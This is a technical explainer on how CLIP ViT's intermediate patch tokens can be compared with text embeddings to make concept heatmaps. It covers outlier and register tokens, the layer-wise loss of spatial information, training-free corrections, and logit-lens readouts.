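# Locating text-defined concepts in the intermediate layers of CLIP's vision transformer

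## What does CLIP compute, and what would a concept heatmap show?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that a picture and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. A user can then score any picture against any phrase, even if nobody labelled training examples for that phrase. This made CLIP a common component in image classification, search and generation.

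CLIP scores a concept against the whole picture. For a photograph of a dog on grass, it returns one number for "dog" and one for "grass", without locating either. However, the most widely used image encoders cut the picture into small squares and keep a separate vector for each square through every layer. Researchers have tried to compare these intermediate vectors with a concept's text vector and overlay the results on the picture as a heatmap. Some want to outline objects without paying people to draw the outlines, and others want to know what in the picture drove CLIP's score. Whether one heatmap can do both depends on how the encoder builds its single vector for the whole picture.

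### From pixels to one image vector

CLIP ViT-B/16 is a small, much-studied CLIP model. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models, with as few changes as possible, in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. "B" stands for the Base size, and "16" means that the model divides an image into square patches 16 pixels wide. The input is 224×224 pixels, which gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches.

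Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix maps them to a vector that, coincidentally, also has 768 numbers. This vector is the first state of a patch token. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention otherwise has no information about the order of its inputs. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed position vectors from a ViT-B/16 image classifier, its accuracy on a few-shot ImageNet test fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. Although they did not test CLIP, their result shows that a model can classify images nearly as accurately without information about the positions of the patches.

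CLIP adds a CLS token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so everything it ends up containing about the dog must come from the patch tokens.

After an initial normalisation, the 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Writing $Z^l$ for all the tokens after layer $l$, each layer performs two updates:

$$\hat{Z}^l = \mathrm{MSA}^l(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})) + Z^{l-1}$$

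$$Z^l = \mathrm{MLP}^l(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^l)) + \hat{Z}^l$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings the 768 entries of each token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention. The MLP is a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units that processes each token separately. The MSA and MLP blocks each add their output to the token's running state, called the residual stream. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) expands these additions to write the final CLS token as its starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs at that position.

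Only attention moves content from one token to another. It works in 12 parallel heads. In each head, learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with every key $k_j$, divides by $\sqrt{64}$, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{head output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

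The block joins the outputs of the 12 heads, maps them back to 768 numbers with one more matrix, and adds the result to token $i$.

Suppose the dog covers 40 patches and an attention head gives each one a weight of 0.02 when updating the CLS token. Those patches then hold 80% of the attention weight, so the head's output comes mostly from their value vectors. Patch tokens are updated the same way, so a token at a grass position can take in information from the dog patches in every layer. By the last layer, it represents more than its own 16×16 pixels.

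After layer 12 the encoder normalises the CLS token, $z_0^{12}$, and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix $P$ with 512 rows and 768 columns:

$$v = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^{12})$$

CLIP compares an image with text using only the vector $v$, which lies in the 512-dimensional space that images and text share, called the joint space. The encoder discards the other 196 tokens. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on scoring generated images, points this out and then uses those tokens.

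### From a word to a score

The user usually puts the concept into a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder, also a transformer, processes the phrase and projects the final state of the end-of-text token into the joint space.

The template matters because web captions are seldom a single noun. Without any training on ImageNet labels, CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies 64.2% of ImageNet images correctly using bare class names, 66.9% using one photo template, and 68.6% using a set of 80 handwritten templates. To combine templates, the code on *zero shot classification*, a documentation page for the open reimplementation OpenCLIP, scales each template's vector to length one, averages the vectors, and scales the average to length one. The first scaling keeps a template with an unusually long vector from dominating the mean. The final vector, $t$, is the concept vector for "dog" in the joint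 space.

CLIP compares the two sides by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. To classify an image, a program computes the similarity for every candidate class and picks the class with the highest value.

Training works with batches of $B$ images and their $B$ captions. Each image vector $v_b$ should be more similar to its own caption's vector $t_b$ than to any other caption in the batch. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment*, write out the loss for one image as

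$$L_b = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_b, t_b)/\tau)}{\sum_{b'=1}^{B} \exp(\cos(v_b, t_{b'})/\tau)}$$

A second, symmetric term in the loss is for matching each caption to its own image among the $B$ images. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. With $\tau = 0.01$, a caption that leads a rival by 0.05 in cosine similarity gets about 148 times the rival's probability. Adding the same constant to all of an image's similarities would leave the loss above unchanged, so a similarity of 0.25 for "dog" means little unless it is compared with another similarity. The same is true of patch scores.

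### Why no heatmap comes out

The loss contains $v_b$, which depends only on the final CLS token. The contrastive loss pulls together only two embeddings per pair, those of the CLS token and the end-of-text token (*CLIP Tricks You*, 2026), so it doesn't compare patches with words.

Training adjusts a network by following gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each internal quantity. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) trace these gradients in *The Explainability Illusion*. The patch tokens that leave layer 12 receive no gradient, because no later computation uses them. Training changes layer 12's weights only through their effect on the CLS token. But it directly shapes the patch tokens that leave layer 11, because the CLS token's update in layer 12 uses their keys and values.

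Even there, training rewards a patch token for being useful after layer 12's attention has weighted and transformed it. The loss never compares the token itself, multiplied directly by $P$, with a text vector. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the match between patches and language as "only indirectly constrained".

The arithmetic still goes through. Patch tokens have the same 768 entries as the CLS token, so anyone can compute

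$$s_i = \cos\big(P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{12}),\, t\big)$$

for each patch $i$. This treats every patch as if it were the CLS token, a use for which CLIP had no training, and it tends to go wrong: in CLIP ViT-B/16 the object's patches outscore the background on average in only 14.3% of images, by Schaffer and colleagues' count.

Schaffer and colleagues prove that being good at whole images need not push a model towards sensible patch scores. They built a toy transformer with one attention block, for a task whose best possible classifier they could write down exactly. The transformer's weights contain a free number $\alpha$ that scales whatever attention moves between tokens. The class token's final logits (the raw class scores), and therefore the loss, are the same for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, so the classification head must in effect undo the scaling. But each patch token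 also keeps its own content through the residual connection, which $\alpha$ does not scale, so the sign of $\alpha$ matters when the head reads a patch token. In expectation, the object's patch scores above the background for positive $\alpha$ and below it for $\alpha \le -1$, and the difference vanishes as $\alpha$ grows without limit in either direction.

The toy example has one-dimensional images and a single object patch, and it does not predict whether a real CLIP model's patches will match the right words. It does show that a correct image score does not guarantee that they will, so this has to be checked for each model.

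OpenAI could have averaged CLIP's final patch tokens instead of using a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that classifiers trained either way perform about equally well, given a suitable learning rate. Averaging would have sent gradients to every final patch token, but the loss would still have depended only on their average. That average can match "dog" even if the dog's patches aren't responsible for the match.

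### Three questions for one map

Here, a heatmap is a set of scores for one concept, one per patch, arranged on the 14×14 grid. Software usually enlarges it to the size of the picture and colours it. Each concept gets its own map, so the photograph of the dog on grass gets one for "dog" and one for "grass". Zhao and colleagues take their concepts from captions. From "a dog in a black car waiting for traffic lights", they extract "dog", "black car" and "traffic lights" and compute a map for each. What a high score means depends on what the map is meant to show.

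**Where is the concept in the image?** We judge answers to this question by a standard outside CLIP, an outline of the dog drawn by people. A good "dog" map is bright inside the outline and dark on the lawn. How the scores were computed doesn't matter, so a map from an altered version of CLIP or a different network would be just as good an answer if it fitted the outline.

**What can be read from each patch feature?** This question concerns the vector that the encoder holds at a position. If a grass token has taken in dog content through attention, a high "dog" score there may be a correct reading of the token, though it is a wrong location for the dog. Naming a patch is also a different task from finding one. Liu and colleagues test the two separately. In one test they average the patch features inside a box that people drew around an object and check which category name is closest. In the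 other they fix the category and check whether the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box. Some invented cosine similarities show how the results can come apart:

| | "dog" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the dog | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Patch on the grass | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Comparing the scores within each row gives both patches the right name. But in the "dog" column, the grass patch scores higher than the dog patch, so the heatmap highlights the wrong place. This happens because the grass patch in this example lies closer to both text vectors than the dog patch does.

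**Which patches produced the image–text score?** The quantity to explain here is the single number $\cos(v, t)$. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) compute how much each patch position added in the direction of $t$. They can do this because an attention block's update to the CLS token is a sum over heads and source tokens. The resulting map need not follow the dog's outline. If the lawn raised the score for "dog" because dogs and lawns often appear in the same photographs, then the lawn should be bright. CLIP does use backgrounds in this way. On Waterbirds, a test set that places land birds and water birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds, Gandelsman and colleagues removed the contributions of attention heads tied to the misleading cue, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 48% to 73%.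 When a model relies on the background like this, a map that highlighted only the bird would leave out part of the explanation.

Researchers do not always say which question their method addresses. Schaffer and colleagues sort existing methods into those that attribute a prediction to the input patches and those that decode the tokens themselves, which corresponds roughly to the questions about the score and about the patch features. *PCLM* (2026), a paper on locating small objects with CLIP, briefly surveys gradient methods such as Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad. It also covers CCI, which masks groups of patch features in attention and records how far the image–text similarity drops, and CLIP Surgery, which changes the attention computation to get more localised similarities. Masking gives direct evidence about what produced the score. Changing the attention may give a better outline of the dog,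 but the resulting tokens are not the ones the original CLIP used to compute its score.

Even the question about the score is ambiguous, because "patch" can mean a square of pixels or the token at that position. By layer 11, the token at a grass position may hold content from the dog. Whatever that content adds to the CLS token then counts as a contribution from the grass position, although it came from pixels that show fur. Blanking out the grass in the photograph can therefore give a different map from removing the grass tokens' contributions in the last layer.

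## Where in the image encoder is spatial information kept, and where is it lost?

CLIP ViT-B/16 ends with one vector for the whole image, and its last attention block loses detail in computing it. Across its 12 heads, the block has 197 value vectors of 768 numbers each, or 151,296 numbers in total. It takes a weighted sum of these vectors to produce a single 768-number update to the CLS token. Many different sets of patches would give the same update. For example, the CLS token would be the same if a dog patch and a lawn patch exchanged both their attention weights and their value vectors.

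The sum may still contain rough position information, since every patch token starts with a position vector and some of that information can pass through attention. But the CLS token has no separate entry for each patch, so it doesn't show which patch supplied the fur. Gandelsman and colleagues avoid this problem by taking each patch's term before the block adds them up. This locates the dog only if the patch tokens still represent their own squares of the image, which they do less and less accurately in CLIP's late layers.

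### Early studies of image classifiers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied vision transformers trained to classify images. They compared tokens in the final block with the pixels of the patch at each position, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when images that are similar under one set of vectors are also similar under the other. Tokens from the interior of the image most resembled the patch at their own position, but tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches.

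They then trained a version without a CLS token, which classifies from the average of the final patch tokens, and found much less localisation. They also trained classifiers on single tokens, with ten labelled images per class. In the averaging model, one token from the highest layer gave about the same accuracy as all of them pooled. In the CLS model, single patch tokens gave poor accuracy, probably because they still held mostly local information. Patch tokens can keep this information because the separate CLS token holds the summary. The residual connections also help preserve it. In the second half of the network, what they carried forward for each patch was large compared with what attention and the MLP added.

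Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) disagreed about the last layer, concluding in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that it mixes the tokens until all hold roughly the same information. In earlier layers of a ViT-B/16 classifier, a single feature's activations often matched the shape of a region in the image. One feature in layer 5, for example, responded to gravel but not to the lizard on it. In the last layer, activations spread almost evenly over the image. They also applied the classification head, which was trained on the CLS token, to single patch tokens without retraining it. It classified 84.2% of ImageNet images correctly from the CLS token, 75.8% from a patch token on average, and 80.2% from the best patch position.

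The test doesn't establish that conclusion. The head tests whether a token contains the class of the picture, but a vector of 768 numbers can encode both the class and the texture of one image patch. Raghu and colleagues measured how much local information remained in the tokens, and Ghiasi and colleagues measured how much global information had been added, so their results can both be true.

A plausible reason for the mixing is that patch tokens pass through the same query, key and value matrices as the CLS token. CLIP's loss uses only the CLS token's output, so training fits the last layer's matrices to that token alone. Matrices that make the CLS token gather information from the whole image will tend to do the same to every patch token. However, neither of the early studies measured the localisation of CLIP's patch tokens. Later work measured it with labels for individual patches and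 found that it starts to decline well before the last layer.

### Telling patches apart and naming them

*Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) measured two properties of patch tokens at each layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 and the larger, 24-layer ViT-L/14. It used 1,000 training images from each of four datasets with labelled regions: Pascal VOC, Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff.

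Visual discriminability involves no text. For two patches, they compute the cosine similarity of the tokens after layer $l$ and use it to guess whether both patches show the same category. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises how good the guesses are:

$$\mathrm{AUC}^l = \Pr\big[\cos(z_i^l, z_j^l) > \cos(z_m^l, z_n^l)\big]$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are a random pair from the same category, and $m$ and $n$ are a random pair from different categories. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

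Text alignment measures how accurately patches can be named. Zhou and colleagues pass each token from layer $l$ through a version of the last layer that has no residual connection or MLP and in which each token attends only to itself. They then project the result into the joint space and label the patch with the category name that has the highest cosine similarity.

On all four datasets, visual discriminability rises through the early layers, peaks, and then falls sharply. The fall occurs in layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16 and in layers 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14. The curves omit the final layer because segmentation methods alter it in different ways. The larger model's AUC also falls further, reaching 0.64 to 0.71 in the second-to-last layer, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 for ViT-B/16.

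Text alignment, by contrast, rises steeply at first and then levels off, with only small gains in the late layers. CLIP's late layers therefore make patches slightly easier to match to text but much harder to tell apart. The low early values may partly reflect the readout rather than the tokens, because the readout uses the last layer's matrices, which never received tokens from layer 3 or 4 during training.

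### What a trained classifier can still recover

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found a similar pattern with different tests. Perception Encoder is a family of image and video encoders that Meta trained, like CLIP, to match pictures with text. The team took features from the intermediate layers of several frozen encoders and tried them on three spatial tasks:

| Encoder | Tracking score (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
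|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 24 layers | 39.4 at layer 17; 37.1 at the last | 39.4 at layer 19; 38.3 at the last | 0.366 at layer 19; 0.397 at the last |
| Largest Perception Encoder, 50 layers | 56.8 at layer 32; 42.8 at the last | 41.5 at layer 44; 38.6 at the last | 0.249 at layer 39; 0.309 at the last |
| DINOv2-L, 24 layers | 58.7 at layer 23; 58.2 at the last | 47.3 at the last | 0.297 at layer 23; 0.308 at the last |

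The best layers for OpenAI's CLIP, 17 to 19, lie near the start of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured in the same architecture. DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without text, loses almost no local content by its last layer, so depth alone doesn't remove local content from a vision transformer. DINOv2's training includes predicting the content of hidden patches, which favors patch tokens that stay local.

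The tasks also use the features differently. Tracking matches patches between video frames by the similarity of their features, with no training, while segmentation trains a linear classifier on labelled patches. With that classifier, the last layer of OpenAI's CLIP is only 1.1 points worse than the best layer. The last layer therefore still contains much of the information that distinguishes the patches, in a form that a trained classifier can use but plain cosine similarity partly misses. A text heatmap has no labelled patches to learn from. If it uses cosine similarity in the original space, the decline affects the heatmap even where the information survives.

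### How outlier tokens arise

In the largest Perception Encoder, attention between patches stays local up to layer 32. At layer 33, a few background tokens start to receive attention from every position. Tracking performs best with features from just before this change, while the tasks with trained decoders perform best with features from later layers.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) described outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large norms that hold little information about their own patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced how these tokens form in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a reimplementation of CLIP trained on different data. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the CLS token then attended strongly to single patches. Fewer than ten of the MLP's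 hidden units had consistently large activations at the outlier positions.

Jiang and colleagues then intervened on ten such units, which they call register neurons. They copied each unit's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared at that patch, and interventions on random units had little effect.

Moving the outliers also shows what happens to the patch underneath. CLIP can misclassify a photograph when a misleading word is written on the object. On about 1,000 images with such words, OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the writing, the rate dropped to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a flat colour instead reduced it to 7.6%. Turning a patch token into an outlier therefore removes the patch's content about as well as painting over the patch.

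Outliers usually occur in plain areas such as sky and walls. Darcet and colleagues suggested that such patches largely repeat their neighbours, so overwriting a few of them reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) checked for this repetition by comparing each patch with its four neighbours at the input. In DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary patches to lie in repetitive areas, and OpenCLIP-B showed a similar pattern. This correlation fits the suggestion but does not explain how the register neurons come to fire on plain patches. Jiang and colleagues left open whether attention and position vectors contribute.

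### What outlier tokens contain

Baxevanakis and colleagues also trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from single tokens. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers.

| Recovered from one token | OpenCLIP-B, ordinary | OpenCLIP-B, outlier | DINOv2-G, ordinary | DINOv2-G, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the image, accuracy | 59.2% | 69.5% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
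| Pixels of its own patch, error | 573 | 984 | 337 | 926 |
| Its own position, accuracy | 6.8% | 8.2% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Its own position, mean distance from the truth | 3.87 | 6.38 | 0.67 | 7.41 |

In both models, an outlier token is better than an ordinary patch token for classifying the whole image and worse for reconstructing its own pixels. The results for predicting a token's position are less clear. In OpenCLIP-B, predictions from outliers have larger errors on average but are exactly right slightly more often, contrary to the paper's statement that outliers do worse at this. Ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP-B don't predict position well either.

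Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to models with more than 300 million parameters, but the reassessment found at least as many in the small OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and none in DINOv2-B. In PVT-b2, a transformer that reduces its grid of tokens in stages, an outlier's position could be predicted from its token with 100% accuracy, but outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying the image. The information in an outlier depends on the architecture, so the OpenCLIP-B figures are the most relevant here.

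Outliers can create bright spots on the lawn in maps of the CLS token's attention because they receive large attention weights. They can also create them in maps of text similarity because they can resemble the CLS token. Zhou and colleagues found that this resemblance grows with depth, while the resemblance to ordinary patch tokens shrinks. So if the picture as a whole matches "dog", an outlier on empty grass may match "dog" too. Outliers don't explain every bright spot, since Baxevanakis and colleagues also saw strong spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps at positions with ordinary norms.

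### Global storage or a constant bias?

Darcet and colleagues interpreted outliers as a kind of memory in which the network stores information about the whole image. Zhou and colleagues found that outlier tokens from different positions, layers and images have cosine similarities above 0.98. This seems to contradict the memory interpretation, because a vector that is nearly the same for every image can't contain much information about any one of them. They propose that outliers mainly act like a bias term, a constant that offsets the average of the features and so makes them easier to align with text. They consider this constant part dominant, though they do not deny that outliers also contain global information.

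Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They studied registers, extra tokens that take over the role of outliers, in the largest DINOv2 model. The register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few of its entries were very large, and these dominate cosine similarity.

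Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose two images give outliers that share one entry of 200, while the other 767 entries are unrelated random numbers with a typical size of 1. The cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{200^2}{200^2 + 767} \approx 0.98$$

even though 767 of the 768 entries have nothing in common. Before each attention block, layer normalisation multiplies every entry by its own learned factor. If that factor shrinks the large entry to the size of the others, the similarity falls to nearly zero, and attention can use the image-specific part. Lappe and Giese observed this kind of rescaling in DINOv2.

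The OpenCLIP-B results show that outliers in that model carry some image-specific information. A linear classifier using them reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while one that received the same vector for every image would get about 0.1%. The outliers' constant part seems to matter too. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%, but it stayed at 71.3% when they moved the outliers to an extra token. They also report that a bias in the attention computation can replace the outliers, which suggests that the network depends on something close to a constant. How much CLIP's final score depends on the image-specific part is less certain.

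### Correcting the late layers

If outliers and the last few layers damage the patch tokens, undoing that damage should improve segmentation. Zhou and colleagues tried this with LHT-CLIP, which adds three corrections to existing methods that already alter the last attention block. None of the corrections requires retraining CLIP.

**Replacing outliers.** Outliers have a few very large entries, so the method finds them with the Hoyer score, a measure of sparsity. For a token $x$ with $D$ entries,

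$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

A token's score is 0 when all entries in its vector have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. If a token in the second-to-last layer scores above 0.5 (0.4 in ViT-L/14), the method replaces it with the average of its normal neighbours. Doing this in earlier layers made segmentation worse, as one would expect if later layers depend on the outliers.

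**Reweighting late layers.** In layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16, and 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14, the method strengthens the residual stream and weakens what each block adds:

$$\hat{Z}^l = (1+\alpha)Z^{l-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSA}^l(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1}))$$

The same change applies to the MLP. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of each block's addition relative to the existing token falls to about 82% of what it was before.

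The outputs of some attention heads separate categories much better than those of others. The method averages the outputs of the best 10 heads in ViT-B/16, or the best 30 in ViT-L/14, and uses the result to find patches that resemble each other. It then averages the features from late layers across matching patches. The selected heads all lie in layers 4 to 9 of ViT-B/16 and layers 2 to 16 of ViT-L/14, before spatial information begins to decline.

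The table gives the average mIoU on four segmentation benchmarks drawn from Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff:

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Replacing outliers only | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Reweighting only | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Best heads only | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The larger model starts out worse and gains more, as expected from the layer curves. All three corrections together raise the AUC before the last layer to between 0.81 and 0.85 in both models, which removes most of the difference between them. Adding the corrections to the ClearCLIP method also closes the gap on a wider set of eight benchmarks, raising the average from 39.2 to 42.7 in ViT-B/16 and from 34.9 to 42.7 in ViT-L/14.

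The results also depend on which layers are reweighted. Starting at layer 9 instead of layer 10 lowers the ViT-B/16 result from 28.1 to 27.7, and starting at layer 14 instead of 17 lowers the ViT-L/14 result from 26.8 to 25.7. In a cruder test, Zhou and colleagues skipped layers 20 to 23 of ViT-L/14 and fed the output of layer 19 into the last layer. With the other two corrections in place, the average over the eight benchmarks was 40.8, compared with 34.9 for the uncorrected model. Those four layers seem to make the model worse at outlining objects.

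These results are good evidence of where the features degrade, but weaker evidence of how. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings on training images from three of the evaluation datasets, and some of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. Replacing outliers and averaging over similar patches both smooth the features, which can improve segmentation regardless of what degraded them. Reweighting also improved text alignment in ViT-L/14, so its gain did not come from visual discriminability alone.

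Zhou and colleagues argue that patch tokens become alike because they all attend to the same few outliers. This mechanism also has a gap, because it can make tokens more alike without lowering AUC. Suppose two patch tokens of length 1 have cosine similarity $s$, and each adds the same vector of length 2, perpendicular to both. Their similarity becomes $(s+4)/5$, so 0.6 turns into 0.92 and 0.2 turns into 0.84. The values move closer together but keep their order, so AUC, which depends only on order, does not change. For AUC to fall, patches must take in unequal amounts of the shared content or lose some of their own. Attention maps alone are not enough to determine which of these happens.

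### What registers repair

To deal with outliers, Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra input tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The large norms then appeared in the registers, and the attention maps over the patches became clean. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for DINOv2, where ImageNet accuracy also rose slightly at every model size, for example from 86.1% to 86.8% in the large model. They could not repeat the comparison for OpenCLIP because nobody has released an OpenCLIP model trained with registers.

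Jiang and colleagues found a way to add registers without training. They append a token of zeros to the input and move the activations of the register neurons to it, so the outliers appear in the new token instead of in the image tokens. In DINOv2, this test-time register works nearly as well as trained ones. On an object discovery test with Pascal VOC 2007 images, it raises correct localisation from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for trained registers.

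In OpenCLIP the benefit is much narrower. Segmentation from the CLS token's attention map improves from 34.7 to 40.0 mIoU, though pixel accuracy falls from 76.0% to 74.2%. Performance barely changes when a linear classifier segments ADE20K from the patch features (40.2 to 40.3) or in object discovery (30.8% to 30.9%). Jiang and colleagues note that Darcet and colleagues also saw little effect on object discovery in OpenCLIP with trained registers. For CLIP-style models, registers seem to clean the maps without much improving the local content of ordinary patches. One likely reason is that every patch still attends to the register, so it can still take in whatever it previously took from the outliers.

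A clean map can also mislead. Lappe and Giese write the attention output for the CLS token in a model with registers as two sums:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

A map of the patch weights $a_i$ covers only the sum over patches, so it omits what the registers contribute. One experiment measured this omission by blocking the last layer's attention to registers in four sizes of DINOv2. In the small and base models, the output from patches alone arranged images almost exactly as the full output did. In the large and giant models, the two arrangements no longer matched closely. For one image in the giant model, the patch sum had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full attention output, although the image's attention map looked tidy.

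Removing the registers does not solve the problem. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, most of the final CLS token comes from the previous layer's CLS token through the residual connection, so patches in the last layer supply only small corrections. Lappe and Giese did not test CLIP. Their base and large models are about the size of CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, respectively, which gives more reason for caution with the larger CLIP, but DINOv2's training differs too much from CLIP's to draw a firm conclusion from size.

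### Changing the training

The training objective strongly influences where local content goes. Starting from an ordinary CLIP recipe for a ViT-L/14, Bolya and colleagues made one change at a time and tested the layers on object detection. Together the changes improved the best layer by almost 10 points, while the last layer stopped improving early. Raising the image resolution in steps during training improved the best layer, but larger batches and a different optimiser, which both help a model fit the contrastive loss, did not. The team suggests the changing grid prevents the model from keeping global tokens in fixed places.

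Perception Encoder computes its image vector by applying an extra attention block to the final patch tokens, so those tokens receive gradient. They still lose local content, and the best layer for tracking is 18 layers before the end. This also weakens the explanation that CLIP's final patch tokens lose local content because they receive no gradient.

Local content can be present in the last layer if the model is trained to keep it there. Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned the largest encoder so that its last layer matched its own frozen layer 41 and also reproduced the patch similarities in object masks from SAM 2.1, Meta's segmentation model. At the last layer, the tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5 and segmentation from 38.6 to 48.9 mIoU. This fine-tuning used no text, so it does nothing to keep the patch features readable with a text vector.

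Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, changed the architecture instead. They noticed that layer normalisation before attention already separates the CLS token from the patch tokens, reducing their cosine similarity to around zero or below. They gave each kind of token its own weights in some layers because the two serve different purposes, but attention still connects them.

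Separate normalisation weights alone add 0.05% to the parameter count. In a ViT-L trained with DINOv2, they raised average segmentation from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.4% to 85.1%. Separating more of the computation in the first half of the network brought segmentation to 65.7 mIoU, while doing so in the second half left it at 64.5. The best version gained about 2 points with 8% more parameters and no extra computation. Separation helped more early in the network, even though CLIP's patch tokens deteriorate late. However, Marouani and colleagues studied DINOv2 and supervised classifiers, and DINOv2 is trained with a patch loss that CLIP lacks.

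## How can a text embedding be compared with the features of an intermediate layer?

In CLIP ViT-B/16, the concept vector $t$ for "dog" has 512 entries and a patch token has 768, so they have no dot product. Trimming the token to 512 entries wouldn't help, because the two vectors use different bases, and the fifth entry of $t$ has no particular connection with the fifth entry of a patch token. Comparing them requires a rule that converts one kind of vector into the other.

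CLIP's final normalisation and projection map image features into the joint space, where they can be compared with text embeddings. The same steps can be applied to an earlier layer, although training fitted them only to the CLS token after layer 12. The alternatives are to learn a new map from that layer to the joint space, or to skip the joint space and train a small classifier for the concept on the layer's features.

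### Applying the final projection early

The direct readout of patch $i$ at layer $l$ is

$$r_i^l = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^l)$$

The result has 512 entries, so it can be compared with $t$. In effect, the readout deletes every layer between $l$ and the output.

The idea comes from the "logit lens" in research on language models. A language model multiplies its final state by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the logit lens multiplies earlier states by the same matrix. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that early layers often give unrelated words and later layers converge on the model's answer. In CLIP, $P$ and a list of text vectors together replace the unembedding matrix.

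*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied the method to image classifiers. Instead of text vectors, it used the rows of the classifier's output matrix, one per class, and compared them with every patch token in every block of seven vision transformers. In the last block of a ViT-B/16, the image's correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens. The correct class also moved up the ranking with depth in all seven models.

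Object tokens matched the correct class in earlier blocks and more often than background tokens, as a useful heatmap requires. But in deep blocks, many background tokens matched it too. In the last block of a ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 71.9% of object tokens and 56.2% of background tokens. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the missing object's class still ranked first for 38.7% of background tokens. Attention can't have copied the class from the object in those cases, so the classifier must also have learned what usually surrounds each class. A lawn patch could match "dog" in CLIP for the same reason.

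Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024) showed maps of this kind for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final-layer readout labelled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet". The readout gave a dog at the input to block 9, and "cat" first appeared at the input to block 10. These results come from a handful of pictures and one classifier, but they suggest that the specific word can appear late in the network.

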